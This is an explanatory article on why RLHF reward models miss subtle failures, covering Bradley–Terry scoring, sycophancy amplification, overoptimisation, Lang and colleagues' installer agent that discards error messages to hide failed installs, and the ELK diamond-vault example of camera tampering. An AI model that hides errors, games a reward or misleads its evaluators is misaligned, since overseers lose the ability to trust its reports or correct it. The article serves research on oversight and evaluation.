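# Reward models that miss hard-to-evaluate failures such as subtle deception and side effects

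## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and what a quick comparison can miss

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. AI developers turn its predictions into a score, which they use to train a second model, such as the language model behind a chatbot. They do this because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

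People comparing two outputs can only judge what they notice. A misleading answer that reads well can win the comparison, and so can software that does its job but deletes somebody's files in the process. The reward model then gives high scores to similar outputs, and the model trained on those scores learns to produce more of them.

In this research, the policy is the model being trained, and the evaluator is the person or AI system that judges its outputs. The true reward is the quality developers care about, such as correctness or benefit to the user. The reward model's score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward during training. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the true reward stays the same or falls.

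### From comparisons to a score

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the procedure into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy. OpenAI's blog post *learning to summarize with human feedback* describes an early project that followed these steps. The company hired about 80 contractors, who compared two summaries of a Reddit post at a time and picked the better one. The accompanying paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reports more than 64,000 comparisons. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these choices, then had a language model write summaries and adjusted it, over the course of a million attempts, towards higher scores. Human judges rated the resulting summaries above those of a model about nine times larger that had only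 learned to imitate human-written summaries.

To get from choices to numbers, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every output a score $r$ and ties the scores to the probability of a choice:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

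Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 means the higher-scoring output wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only gaps matter, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which describes this formulation as dominant in current practice, therefore warns against reading the score as a probability that an answer is correct.

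Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the evaluators' actual choices come out as likely as possible. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the quantity to minimise is the average, over all comparisons, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The loss for a pair is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen output leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. It is calculated only from the two scores and the evaluator's choice, with no term for truth or harm.

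A comparison also records only which response the evaluator chose, not how they weighed qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models to predict the choices in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Using the text alone, none reached 0.74 on a scale (ROC-AUC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With extra signals such as response length and toxicity scores, the best reached 0.84. Comparisons also don't record how strongly the evaluator preferred one response. Casper and colleagues imagine an action A that evaluators always recognise as worth 1, and an action B that they recognise as worth 10 in 40% of cases but score as 0 in the other 60% because they overlook its value. Evaluators would prefer A in most comparisons, even though B is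 worth 4 on average by their own faulty scores.

### From a score to a policy

In the last step the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

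Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this change is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from outputs roughly like the starting model's, and there is little reason to trust its scores on very different outputs.

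This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If one answer scores higher than another by $\Delta r$, the best policy multiplies the odds of giving it rather than the other by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, a small difference in score can change the odds greatly.

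Rafailov and colleagues then rearranged the solution to show that any policy is optimal for some reward, namely $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons with the same kind of loss. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It is simpler to run, but it learns from the same pairs and the same choices, so an answer that wrongly won its comparison still gains probability.

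### A worked example

Evaluators don't have to be especially foolish to pick a misleading answer over an honest one 60% of the time. Suppose they catch the problem in a quarter of comparisons and always pick the honest answer when they do. If they pick the misleading answer in 80% of the remaining comparisons, they pick it 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of the time overall.

If evaluators prefer the misleading answer in 60% of comparisons, the reward model fits this with a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, about 0.41 in favour of the misleading answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a misleading answer by $e^{\ln 1.5/0.1} = 1.5^{10}$, about 58. If the starting model misled 10% of the time, its odds rise from 1 to 9 to roughly 58 to 9. The trained model then misleads about 87% of the time, even though the evaluators' judgment was only slightly worse than a coin toss.

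The share of misleading answers depends heavily on $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in one of their experiments. In the example, these values would make 99.7%, 87%, 14% and 11% of answers misleading, respectively. The share also depends on how often the model gives misleading answers at the start. If it began with one in a thousand, it would end up with about 5% at $\beta = 0.1$.

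The calculation makes four assumptions that don't hold in practice: there are only two kinds of answer, all answers of one kind get the same score, the reward model reproduces the 60% exactly, and training reaches the optimum. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) drop the first two assumptions and prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's answers. Under weak optimisation, the trait becomes more common if answers that have it score higher on average than answers that lack it.

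They also show that winning most comparisons does not guarantee a higher average score, which matters for failures that are hard to see. Suppose nine in ten misleading answers are subtle and beat honest answers 60% of the time, while the tenth is blatant and loses 99% of the time. The blatant answer's very low score pulls the average for misleading answers below that for honest ones, so gentle training reduces misleading answers overall. With stronger training, at $\beta = 0.1$, the blatant answers vanish but the subtle ones multiply, and misleading answers rise from 10% to about 85% of all answers, though a developer looking only at average scores would have expected them to fall.

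Shapira and colleagues tested their account on public reward models, using questions in which the user puts forward a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on 30 to 40% of the questions. The team then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On the questions where agreement had scored higher, drawing more responses made the selected response more likely to agree with the user's error. On the other questions, which were the majority, it made the selected response more truthful.

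### Random errors and systematic errors

Evaluators often make careless mistakes, but a reward model can still learn the right preference despite many of them. Suppose attentive evaluators would pick the honest answer 80% of the time, but half of the labels are coin tosses. The honest answer then wins 65% of comparisons. The learned reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62 but still favors the honest answer, and with enough comparisons the developer can measure it accurately. Experiments in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) support this. Reward models trained on randomly corrupted labels were tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark where guessing scores 0.5. They scored 0.804 with a quarter of the labels corrupted, 0.757 with half, 0.722 with three quarters, and 0.532 when every label was random.

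An error that most evaluators share instead moves the preference to the wrong side of 50%. In the 60/40 example, a hundred comparisons estimate the preference to within about ten percentage points (the usual 95% margin), so the developer might by chance see no preference. Ten thousand comparisons estimate it to within about one point, so with more data the reward model more reliably learns the wrong preference.

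*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) illustrates how a small shift in preferences can have a large effect. If a shared condition moves a preference from 50% to 53%, the reward gap changes by about 0.12, which at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds by 3.3. The paper is about strain on raters. It presents a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and nobody has yet measured the effect in real preference data. But the same arithmetic applies to any error that evaluators share, including a shared inability to see something.

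Errors in real preference labels seem to be more common on some prompts than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, and argues that disagreement in preference data rises on complex or ambiguous prompts. Those are also the prompts where evaluators are most likely to miss a subtle failure. *CleanRM* (2026) proposes using a small set of clean labels to correct for errors that vary from example to example. That seems sensible where a careful evaluator could get the label right, but if even a careful evaluator cannot see the failure, the clean labels will miss it too.

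### Three ways for the reward to go wrong

An evaluator's misjudgment is one source of bad rewards, and it is easy to confuse with two others that call for different repairs.

A reward model can generalise badly even when its labels are correct. Many different scoring rules fit the same set of comparisons, and Casper and colleagues note that this is true even with unlimited data. The model may learn to reward a feature that happened to accompany good answers in training. *C2* (2026) describes reward models that output a single number as sensitive to superficial features and weak outside their training domain.

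The policy can also push the score beyond the range where it is meaningful, which is called overoptimisation. OpenAI encountered this early, in its summarisation project. Under strong optimisation, the model summarised a post by a 28-year-old who wondered about taking up gymnastics in a text that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Labellers did not rate such summaries as highly as the reward model did, and OpenAI concluded that optimising the reward model eventually "actually makes things worse".

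Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels in the necessary numbers would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the evaluator. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and policies trained against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the score it was training on kept climbing. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed the curve

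$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $b$ are constants that depend on things such as the reward model's size. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. The KL penalty did no more than stop training early: at any given distance from the start, policies with and without it reached the same gold score, although the authors suspect that this finding is sensitive to their settings. DPO offers no escape, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that have no separate reward model.

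A recent follow-up shows how slowly extra data pays off even when the labels carry no shared bias. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL distance. Where data is the bottleneck, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion. Their practical advice is to let $K$ grow with the logarithm of $M$, since a larger distance risks overoptimisation.

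In all of these experiments the gold model is right by definition, which makes them clean studies of overoptimisation but limits what they can show about failures that evaluators miss. When a policy overoptimises, the evaluator can see the damage. The summaries turn to gibberish and approval drops, so the developer can stop earlier or collect fresh labels. In the 60/40 example, honesty declines from the first training step while approval keeps rising, and the reward model predicts the evaluators perfectly. Checking the finished policy with the same kind of evaluator will not expose the problem either. As Casper and colleagues note, human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so the two tend to fail together.

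### Reward models beside tests and AI graders in 2026

Developers no longer send everything through a learned reward model. According to Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a program usually compares mathematical answers with known solutions or runs code against tests, while reward models and AI judges cover tasks that have no such check. The classic reward model's share of these remaining tasks is changing. *Open Rubric System* (2026) calls reward models that output a single number the standard interface in RLHF, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has dropped them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its models learned hard-to-verify tasks from a grader that writes out its judgment using a rubric, a list of criteria, and needed only a small set of human annotations.

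AI graders are cheap. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial tasks. They found that two inexpensive choices of grader came on average within one to three points of the best grader they tried, though very weak graders could do harm. However, other AI models marked the final results, and the authors acknowledge that these judges may share biases, so an error that all of them overlook would not show up in the scores. The training also ran without an effective KL penalty, so it lacked the restraint used in the worked example. Rubrics do not change the basic situation, because they "remain proxy objectives" (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

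This division of labour leaves learned judgment, human or artificial, in charge of the tasks where checking is hardest.

### What the evaluator lacks

An evaluator can miss a failure for several reasons, and they differ in what it would take to bring the failure to light.

| The evaluator lacks | Example | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the whole state | A program reports success while its error messages go to a file nobody opens | Showing the hidden part |
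| Time or expertise | A summary misstates a figure from page 80 of the source | A longer check, or a specialist |
| Knowledge of later consequences | Advice pleases the user today and costs them money next month | Waiting for the outcome, or a good forecast of it |
| Sight of the trajectory, the full record of an agent's actions and observations | An agent finishes its task after changing settings it had no reason to touch | The record itself, and someone to read it |

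Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which would need a method other than RLHF. They count partial observation as tractable, and their example is a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The evaluators saw only flat images, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be grasping it. A second camera might well have fixed the problem.

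"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classes the difficulty of evaluating hard tasks as a fundamental problem, because extra time does not always help. In one study it cites, people who checked machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. The paper also classes people's susceptibility to being misled as fundamental, because training then rewards whatever misleads them.

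The paper calls this distinction soft, and it looks even softer for software agents. It is easy to show an evaluator a complete trajectory of twenty steps. When there are many thousands, the evaluator can see every step but has no time to read them all, so showing the full trajectory replaces a lack of visibility with a lack of time. Later consequences are a harder case because they do not exist yet when the evaluator compares the two outputs, so even a careful comparison will not reveal them.

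## An installer that hides its errors: feedback from an evaluator who sees only part of the work

The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object comes from an early RLHF project that OpenAI ran with the AI company DeepMind. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how evaluators compared pairs of short video clips. This worked well for teaching a simulated robot to backflip, which took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time. It worked badly for grasping, because the evaluators could not judge depth in the video and approved of a hand that was merely in front of the object. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate.

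The researchers could make that repair because they had noticed the trick and knew what information the evaluators lacked. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what RLHF teaches when nobody notices such a trick. They had in mind newer systems, such as chatbots whose users rate them thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages they read. To study the question, they used a mathematical model in which the policy can observe everything but the evaluator can observe only part of it.

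### What RLHF learns from a partial view

In the model, a task is a series of states, such as "driver installed" or "installation failed", and the policy chooses an action in each state. Each state has a true reward, and the sum of these rewards over a whole run $s$ is the run's true return, $G(s)$.

The evaluator doesn't see the run itself but only an observation of it, $O(s)$, such as a log file. Several different runs can produce the same log. The evaluator therefore forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, which is the probability they give to each run $s'$ that might lie behind the log. They then judge the log by the average return they expect:

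$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

When the evaluator compares two logs, the difference in $G_{\text{obs}}$ determines the probability of each choice through the Bradley–Terry formula. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw the full runs. With unlimited comparisons, it recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ from the choices, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. It then trains the policy to maximise the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, which Lang and colleagues call $J_{\text{obs}}$. This measures how good the work looks to the evaluator, but the developers wanted to maximise $J$, the average of the true return $G$, which measures how good the work is.

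The two can differ in either direction. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

Averaging over all the runs that a policy produces gives $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for the policy. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two kinds of failure, each relative to a reference policy, for which they take the truly best one:

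- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher $\bar E^+$ than the reference and also a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better, and the evaluator overrates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower $\bar E^-$ than the reference but also a lower $J$. The evaluator underrates it less, but the work itself is worse.

Neither definition mentions intent. Training can produce deceptive inflation in a policy that has no plan to mislead, just by making the flattering runs more frequent. Overjustification is less intuitive, since keeping people informed is usually good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting telling an adviser about last week's work. The student could have reported in 15 minutes and left the rest for planning, so the adviser is better informed but the time is badly spent.

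### Why at least one of the two must occur

The paper's central theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that a given state always looks the same to the evaluator. If the policy RLHF prefers is not truly optimal, and RLHF would not prefer the truly best policy, then the policy RLHF prefers must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one.

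The proof starts from a simple identity. For any run, overestimation minus underestimation equals the gap between how good the run looks and how good it is. Averaged over a policy's runs, this becomes

$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

When the policy that RLHF selects replaces the truly best policy, $J_{\text{obs}}$ rises, because RLHF selects for it, and $J$ falls, because the new policy is not truly optimal. The right-hand side therefore grows, so the left-hand side must grow too, which requires $\bar E^+$ to rise or $\bar E^-$ to fall. A rise in $\bar E^+$ together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a fall in $\bar E^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

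Determinism matters because it lets RLHF recover $G_{\text{obs}}$ exactly. If the same state could produce different logs by chance, the choice probabilities would be averages over those logs, and working backwards from them would give something other than $G_{\text{obs}}$. The result also applies to DPO, which learns from the same choices. It doesn't quantify the loss of true return, which may be trivial or severe depending on the task.

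### How suspicious the evaluator has to be

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI agent that installs software. It first installs the driver for an Nvidia graphics card and can then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The evaluator reads the log, but the agent can discard error messages by adding a short instruction to its command. If the CUDA installation then succeeds, the success appears in the log as usual. If it fails, nothing about CUDA appears in the log, just as if the agent had stopped after installing the driver.

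The driver is worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. A failed installation loses 5 points, and a failure that the agent has hidden loses an additional $c$, because the evaluator dislikes having failures hidden from them. Let $h$ be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log shows only the driver.

| After installing the driver, the agent | The log shows | True return | Return as the evaluator judges it |
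|---|---|---|---|
| stops | driver only | 1 | $1 - h(5+c)$ |
| tries CUDA openly and fails | driver, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| tries CUDA with errors discarded and fails | driver only | $-4-c$ | $1 - h(5+c)$ |
| tries CUDA either way and succeeds | driver and CUDA | 11 | 11 |

Discarding errors changes nothing when the installation succeeds, so only the failures matter. Hiding a failure looks better than showing it when

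$$1 - h(5+c) > -4, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad h < \frac{5}{5+c}$$

With $c = 1$, hiding stops being advantageous only when the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The threshold falls to 50% with $c = 5$ and to 10% with a penalty of 45. An evaluator who is merely unsure what happened is therefore not nearly suspicious enough to discourage hiding, unless they mind concealment far more than failure.

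Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, $c$ is 1 and the evaluator is 50% suspicious. The open installer has an average return of 3.5, and the evaluator estimates it correctly. The installer that discards errors has a true average return of 3, but the evaluator estimates it at 4.5, so RLHF selects it. This is deceptive inflation, and the evaluator overestimates the return by 1.5 points on average.

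Evaluators make hiding a failure more attractive when they punish open failure harshly. The 5 in the numerator is the penalty for an open failure. If that penalty were only 1 point, with $c$ still at 1, the threshold would drop from 83% to 50%.

Lang and colleagues checked the formula by running RLHF with a simulated evaluator across many levels of suspicion and penalty. The learned behaviour switched from hiding errors to installing openly exactly where the formula predicts.

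The agent gains from hiding errors because the evaluator's suspicion stays fixed. Lang and colleagues also consider an ideal reasoner who knows the agent's policy. This evaluator may still misjudge a single run, but their judgments are correct on average, so $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$. If they knew that the agent always discards errors, they would read every driver-only log as a failure, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. In ordinary RLHF, the policy also keeps changing during training, while the reward model still reflects what evaluators believed when they made their comparisons.

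### When no level of suspicion is right

Making the evaluator more suspicious solves the problem above because trying to install CUDA was the right decision there. But if the installation succeeds less than a third of the time, trying has a negative expected gain, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. In that case, standard RLHF never finds the right policy, whatever the evaluator believes, as long as the installation has some chance of succeeding.

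This is because stopping always produces the ambiguous driver-only log. Trying CUDA with errors discarded produces the same log when it fails and a visible success when it works, so it can only look better than stopping. Raising the evaluator's suspicion above the threshold makes hiding look bad, but it makes stopping look even worse. With a 10% chance of success, $c = 1$ and 90% suspicion, stopping has a true value of 1 but looks like −4.4 to the evaluator. Trying openly has a true and apparent value of −2.5. The agent therefore learns overjustification, attempting an installation that fails nine times in ten but whose open error messages show that it is concealing nothing.

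The paper's other example reverses the role of silence. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a numerical library. By default the log reports only errors, so a successful NumPy installation is silent. The agent can also ask for verbose output, which proves that the installation worked but produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. A successful installation earns 5 points, or 4 with the verbose log, and a failed one loses 1 point.

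The evaluator who sees a silent log now has to judge how likely it is that the installation succeeded. Suppose NumPy installs successfully half the time. If the evaluator puts the chance that silence means success at 10%, a silent success earns almost no credit, so the agent learns to produce verbose logs every time, and the evaluator loses one point per success to needless reading. If the evaluator puts it at 90%, the agent learns to stop after installing Python and receive credit for a NumPy installation it never attempted. The agent switches from the first behavior to the second when the evaluator's estimate reaches 30%.

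Whatever the level of trust, the agent never learns the best policy, which is to install NumPy quietly. A quiet success looks the same as stopping, but stopping can't produce a visible error, so stopping always looks better.

Changing how the evaluator answers the comparisons doesn't always help either. Lang and colleagues construct a task with three actions in which the best action usually leads to a result that looks just like a mediocre one, but occasionally gives a visibly different, poor result. If the evaluator rates the shared appearance higher, RLHF picks the mediocre action, because it never gives the poor result. If they rate it lower, RLHF picks the third action, which leads directly to the poor result. No set of preferences between the two appearances makes RLHF pick the best action.

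### Correcting for the evaluator's belief

Standard RLHF goes wrong here partly because it treats the evaluator's approval as approval of what happened instead of what the evaluator thought had happened. If developers knew that the people watching the robot hand believed it was holding the object, they could record their approval as approval of real grasping.

Lang and colleagues turn this into a method, which assumes that the developer knows the belief $B$ exactly. For each candidate return function, the developer can calculate which choices an evaluator with that belief would make, and keep the candidate if those choices match the evaluator's actual ones.

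In the NumPy example, this leaves only one possible answer. The developer can work out the value of stopping after Python from runs with unmistakable logs. An evaluator who gives a silent log a 10% chance of being a quiet success rates it 0.5 points higher than stopping. Since 0.5 is 10% of 5, a quiet success must be worth 5 points more than stopping.

In the CUDA example, several sets of values fit the feedback, even with unlimited data. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, the feedback fits a value of 10 for each, but it also fits 0 for a success with errors left visible and 20 for one with errors discarded. A developer who ends up with 0 and 20 will train the agent to discard errors, despite having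 modelled the evaluator perfectly.

Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity and describe it exactly. Write $\mathbf{B}$ for the matrix of beliefs, which turns the returns of runs into the returns that the evaluator expects from each log. Write $\Gamma$ for the matrix that adds up the rewards of states into the returns of runs. The ambiguity is

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

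The first part, the kernel of $\mathbf{B}$, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero for every log and so leaves the evaluator's choices the same. The second part, the image of $\Gamma$, contains only returns that come from adding up rewards for individual states. If zero is the only change that belongs to both, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant. Otherwise, no learning method can tell the remaining candidates apart without a further assumption. In one of the paper's examples, some of the candidates lead to worse policies than standard RLHF would produce.

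The team tested the method in four settings with a simulated evaluator and an extra penalty of 1 for hiding errors or producing verbose logs.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF learns to | With the belief modelled, the agent learns to | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | discard errors | discard errors | install openly |
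| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | install openly | stop after the driver | stop after the driver |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | stop after Python | install quietly | install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | produce verbose logs | install quietly | install quietly |

Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings, and the corrected method found it in three. However, the theory predicts that ambiguity remains in both CUDA settings, and the paper attributes the CUDA success in the second row to luck. The method therefore worked for the intended reason only in the two NumPy settings.

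### How far the result carries

Developers do not know what their evaluators believe. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough mistake about the belief causes only a limited mistake in the inferred return. Even a small mistake can still change what the agent does. In the last row of the table, the evaluator gives a quiet success a 10% chance. If the developer assumes 13% instead, the same feedback implies that a quiet success is worth about 3.8 points, less than the 4 points for a verbose one. The agent then goes back to producing verbose logs, which lowers its return by only half a point per run on average.

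The model also idealises the evaluator, who weighs every run that could have produced a log, calculates an expected return and chooses accordingly, with random error of a convenient form. The authors concede that real people don't do this, but they regard the assumption as generous and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. That seems fair as an argument that the failures exist, but it is less reassuring about the remedy, which depends on the evaluator following the formula.

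The environments are tiny. The CUDA task has seven states and eight distinguishable runs, and the simulated evaluator supplied exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs. A developer can write the evaluator's belief here as a small table. But a coding agent's log may have thousands of lines, and nobody has a probability for each history that could have produced it. The experiments confirm that the mathematics works as intended, but they don't estimate how often deployed models hide errors because of RLHF.

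In a follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) agree that it is unrealistic to assume people hold beliefs about whole histories. They assume instead that people think in features, such as "the code is correct" or "the agent deleted a file". The evaluator judges how strongly each feature is present, weights it by how much they like or dislike it, and adds up the results.

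In more practical terms, feedback is sufficient to remove the ambiguity if the evaluator's impressions, across all the observations they judge, cover every combination of features that can really occur. The evaluator must therefore believe, at least sometimes, that each kind of problem is present. They don't have to catch every deleted file, but if they never suspect a deletion, their choices don't show how much they would mind one.

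Developers would still have to know how people's impressions relate to what happened, and Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model for this. The model would process what the evaluator saw, and the developer would fit a simple reward function to the model's internal representation to predict the evaluator's choices. The developer would then apply the same reward function to the model's representation of the full run. When evaluators merely lack information, this is close to ordinary RLHF, except that the developer trains the reward model on the comparisons using only what the evaluators saw.

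The problem gets harder when evaluators see everything but don't understand it, because the AI model would then have to share their blind spots. Lang and Forré propose prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their plan, and they ran no experiments.

### Asking the model what happened

Another approach is to leave the evaluator's beliefs alone and get the missing facts from the AI system. The agent that discarded its error messages may well have information about whether the installation failed. If the evaluator could ask the agent and rely on its answer, the evaluator would have little need for the log.

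Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the difficulty with this idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions, and the system searches for actions whose forecast video looks good to people. Some of those actions might protect the diamond, while others might let a thief take it and make the camera show a false picture. To forecast the false picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is how to train a system to report such facts.

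The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People would train it on scenes simple enough for them to know the right answers, and hope that it also answers honestly about complicated ones. But two very different reporters would pass that training:

- A **direct translator** converts what the predictor represents into human terms.
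- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

On simple scenes the person's conclusion is correct, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, and training does not favor the direct translator. When the camera shows a false picture, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Mistakes in the training answers favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and so fits the data better. In the installer example, a human simulator asked about CUDA would give the answer the evaluator would have guessed from the log.

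Christiano and colleagues recommend installing more sensors, the same kind of fix as the white lines in the robot video. But they are unwilling to rely on sensors, because a capable enough system might find plans that defeat any given set, and because people would be adding them to protect the diamond from their own security system. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. The Alignment Research Center's later update, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, describes another approach, which is to distinguish cases where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay in place from cases where it forecasts that someone will tamper with the cameras.

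Lang and colleagues still described ELK as unsolved in 2024, and recent experiments address smaller versions of it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies three families of language models trained to keep a secret, in one case the user's gender. Some of the techniques the researchers tried use only a model's outputs and others also examine its internals. Both kinds helped auditors uncover the secrets more often. The researchers could check the auditors' answers because they had planted the secrets themselves, whereas with a real agent, nobody may know that there is anything to look for.

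Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to avoid using a separate reporter. During training they tell the policy in plain words how biased or unreliable its evaluator is, and when they later use it, they tell it that the evaluator is good. In one test, a model learned to write about politics from slanted examples, each labelled with its slant. When asked for unbiased text, it gave even-handed responses 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained without labels. The original model, which had never seen the slanted examples, reached 82%.

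In their other test, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right, and the reward for agreeing with wrong answers varied with how suggestible the evaluator was. After ordinary training, the model wrongly agreed about 48% of the time. With accurate descriptions of the evaluator, this fell to 22% on average, but the model kept wrongly agreeing in three of nine training runs. The feedback was also only partly bad, because wrongly agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points during training and correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1, so honesty earned more in half of that range.

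## Length, formatting and confidence: the surface features that reward models reward

Unlike the evaluator of the software installer, who saw only a log, a person who rates a chatbot's answer can usually read all of it, but checking whether it is true takes time. The answer's length, layout and tone are obvious. If the answers evaluators prefer tend to share these features, a reward model can learn to score the features instead of the quality that evaluators were trying to judge.

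### Measuring what a score responds to

Researchers can use regression to find out what drives a score. They collect many answers, record the features of each, and fit an equation that predicts the score from those features. The weight on a feature estimates how much the score changes when that feature is present and the others stay the same. Features often occur together, which makes the weights hard to interpret. For example, long answers often contain more information, so a positive weight on length may partly be a reward for information.

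The alternative is to change one feature and keep the content fixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite an answer to add a feature such as jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, because rewriting leaves its own traces, which both rewrites contain. If the reward model scores the two differently, the jargon is the likely cause. Some features can be detected without a language model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text.

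### What raters miss in a confident answer

The same methods work on people. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check 900 texts, mostly written by language models, for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression of the scores on the errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered them much less.

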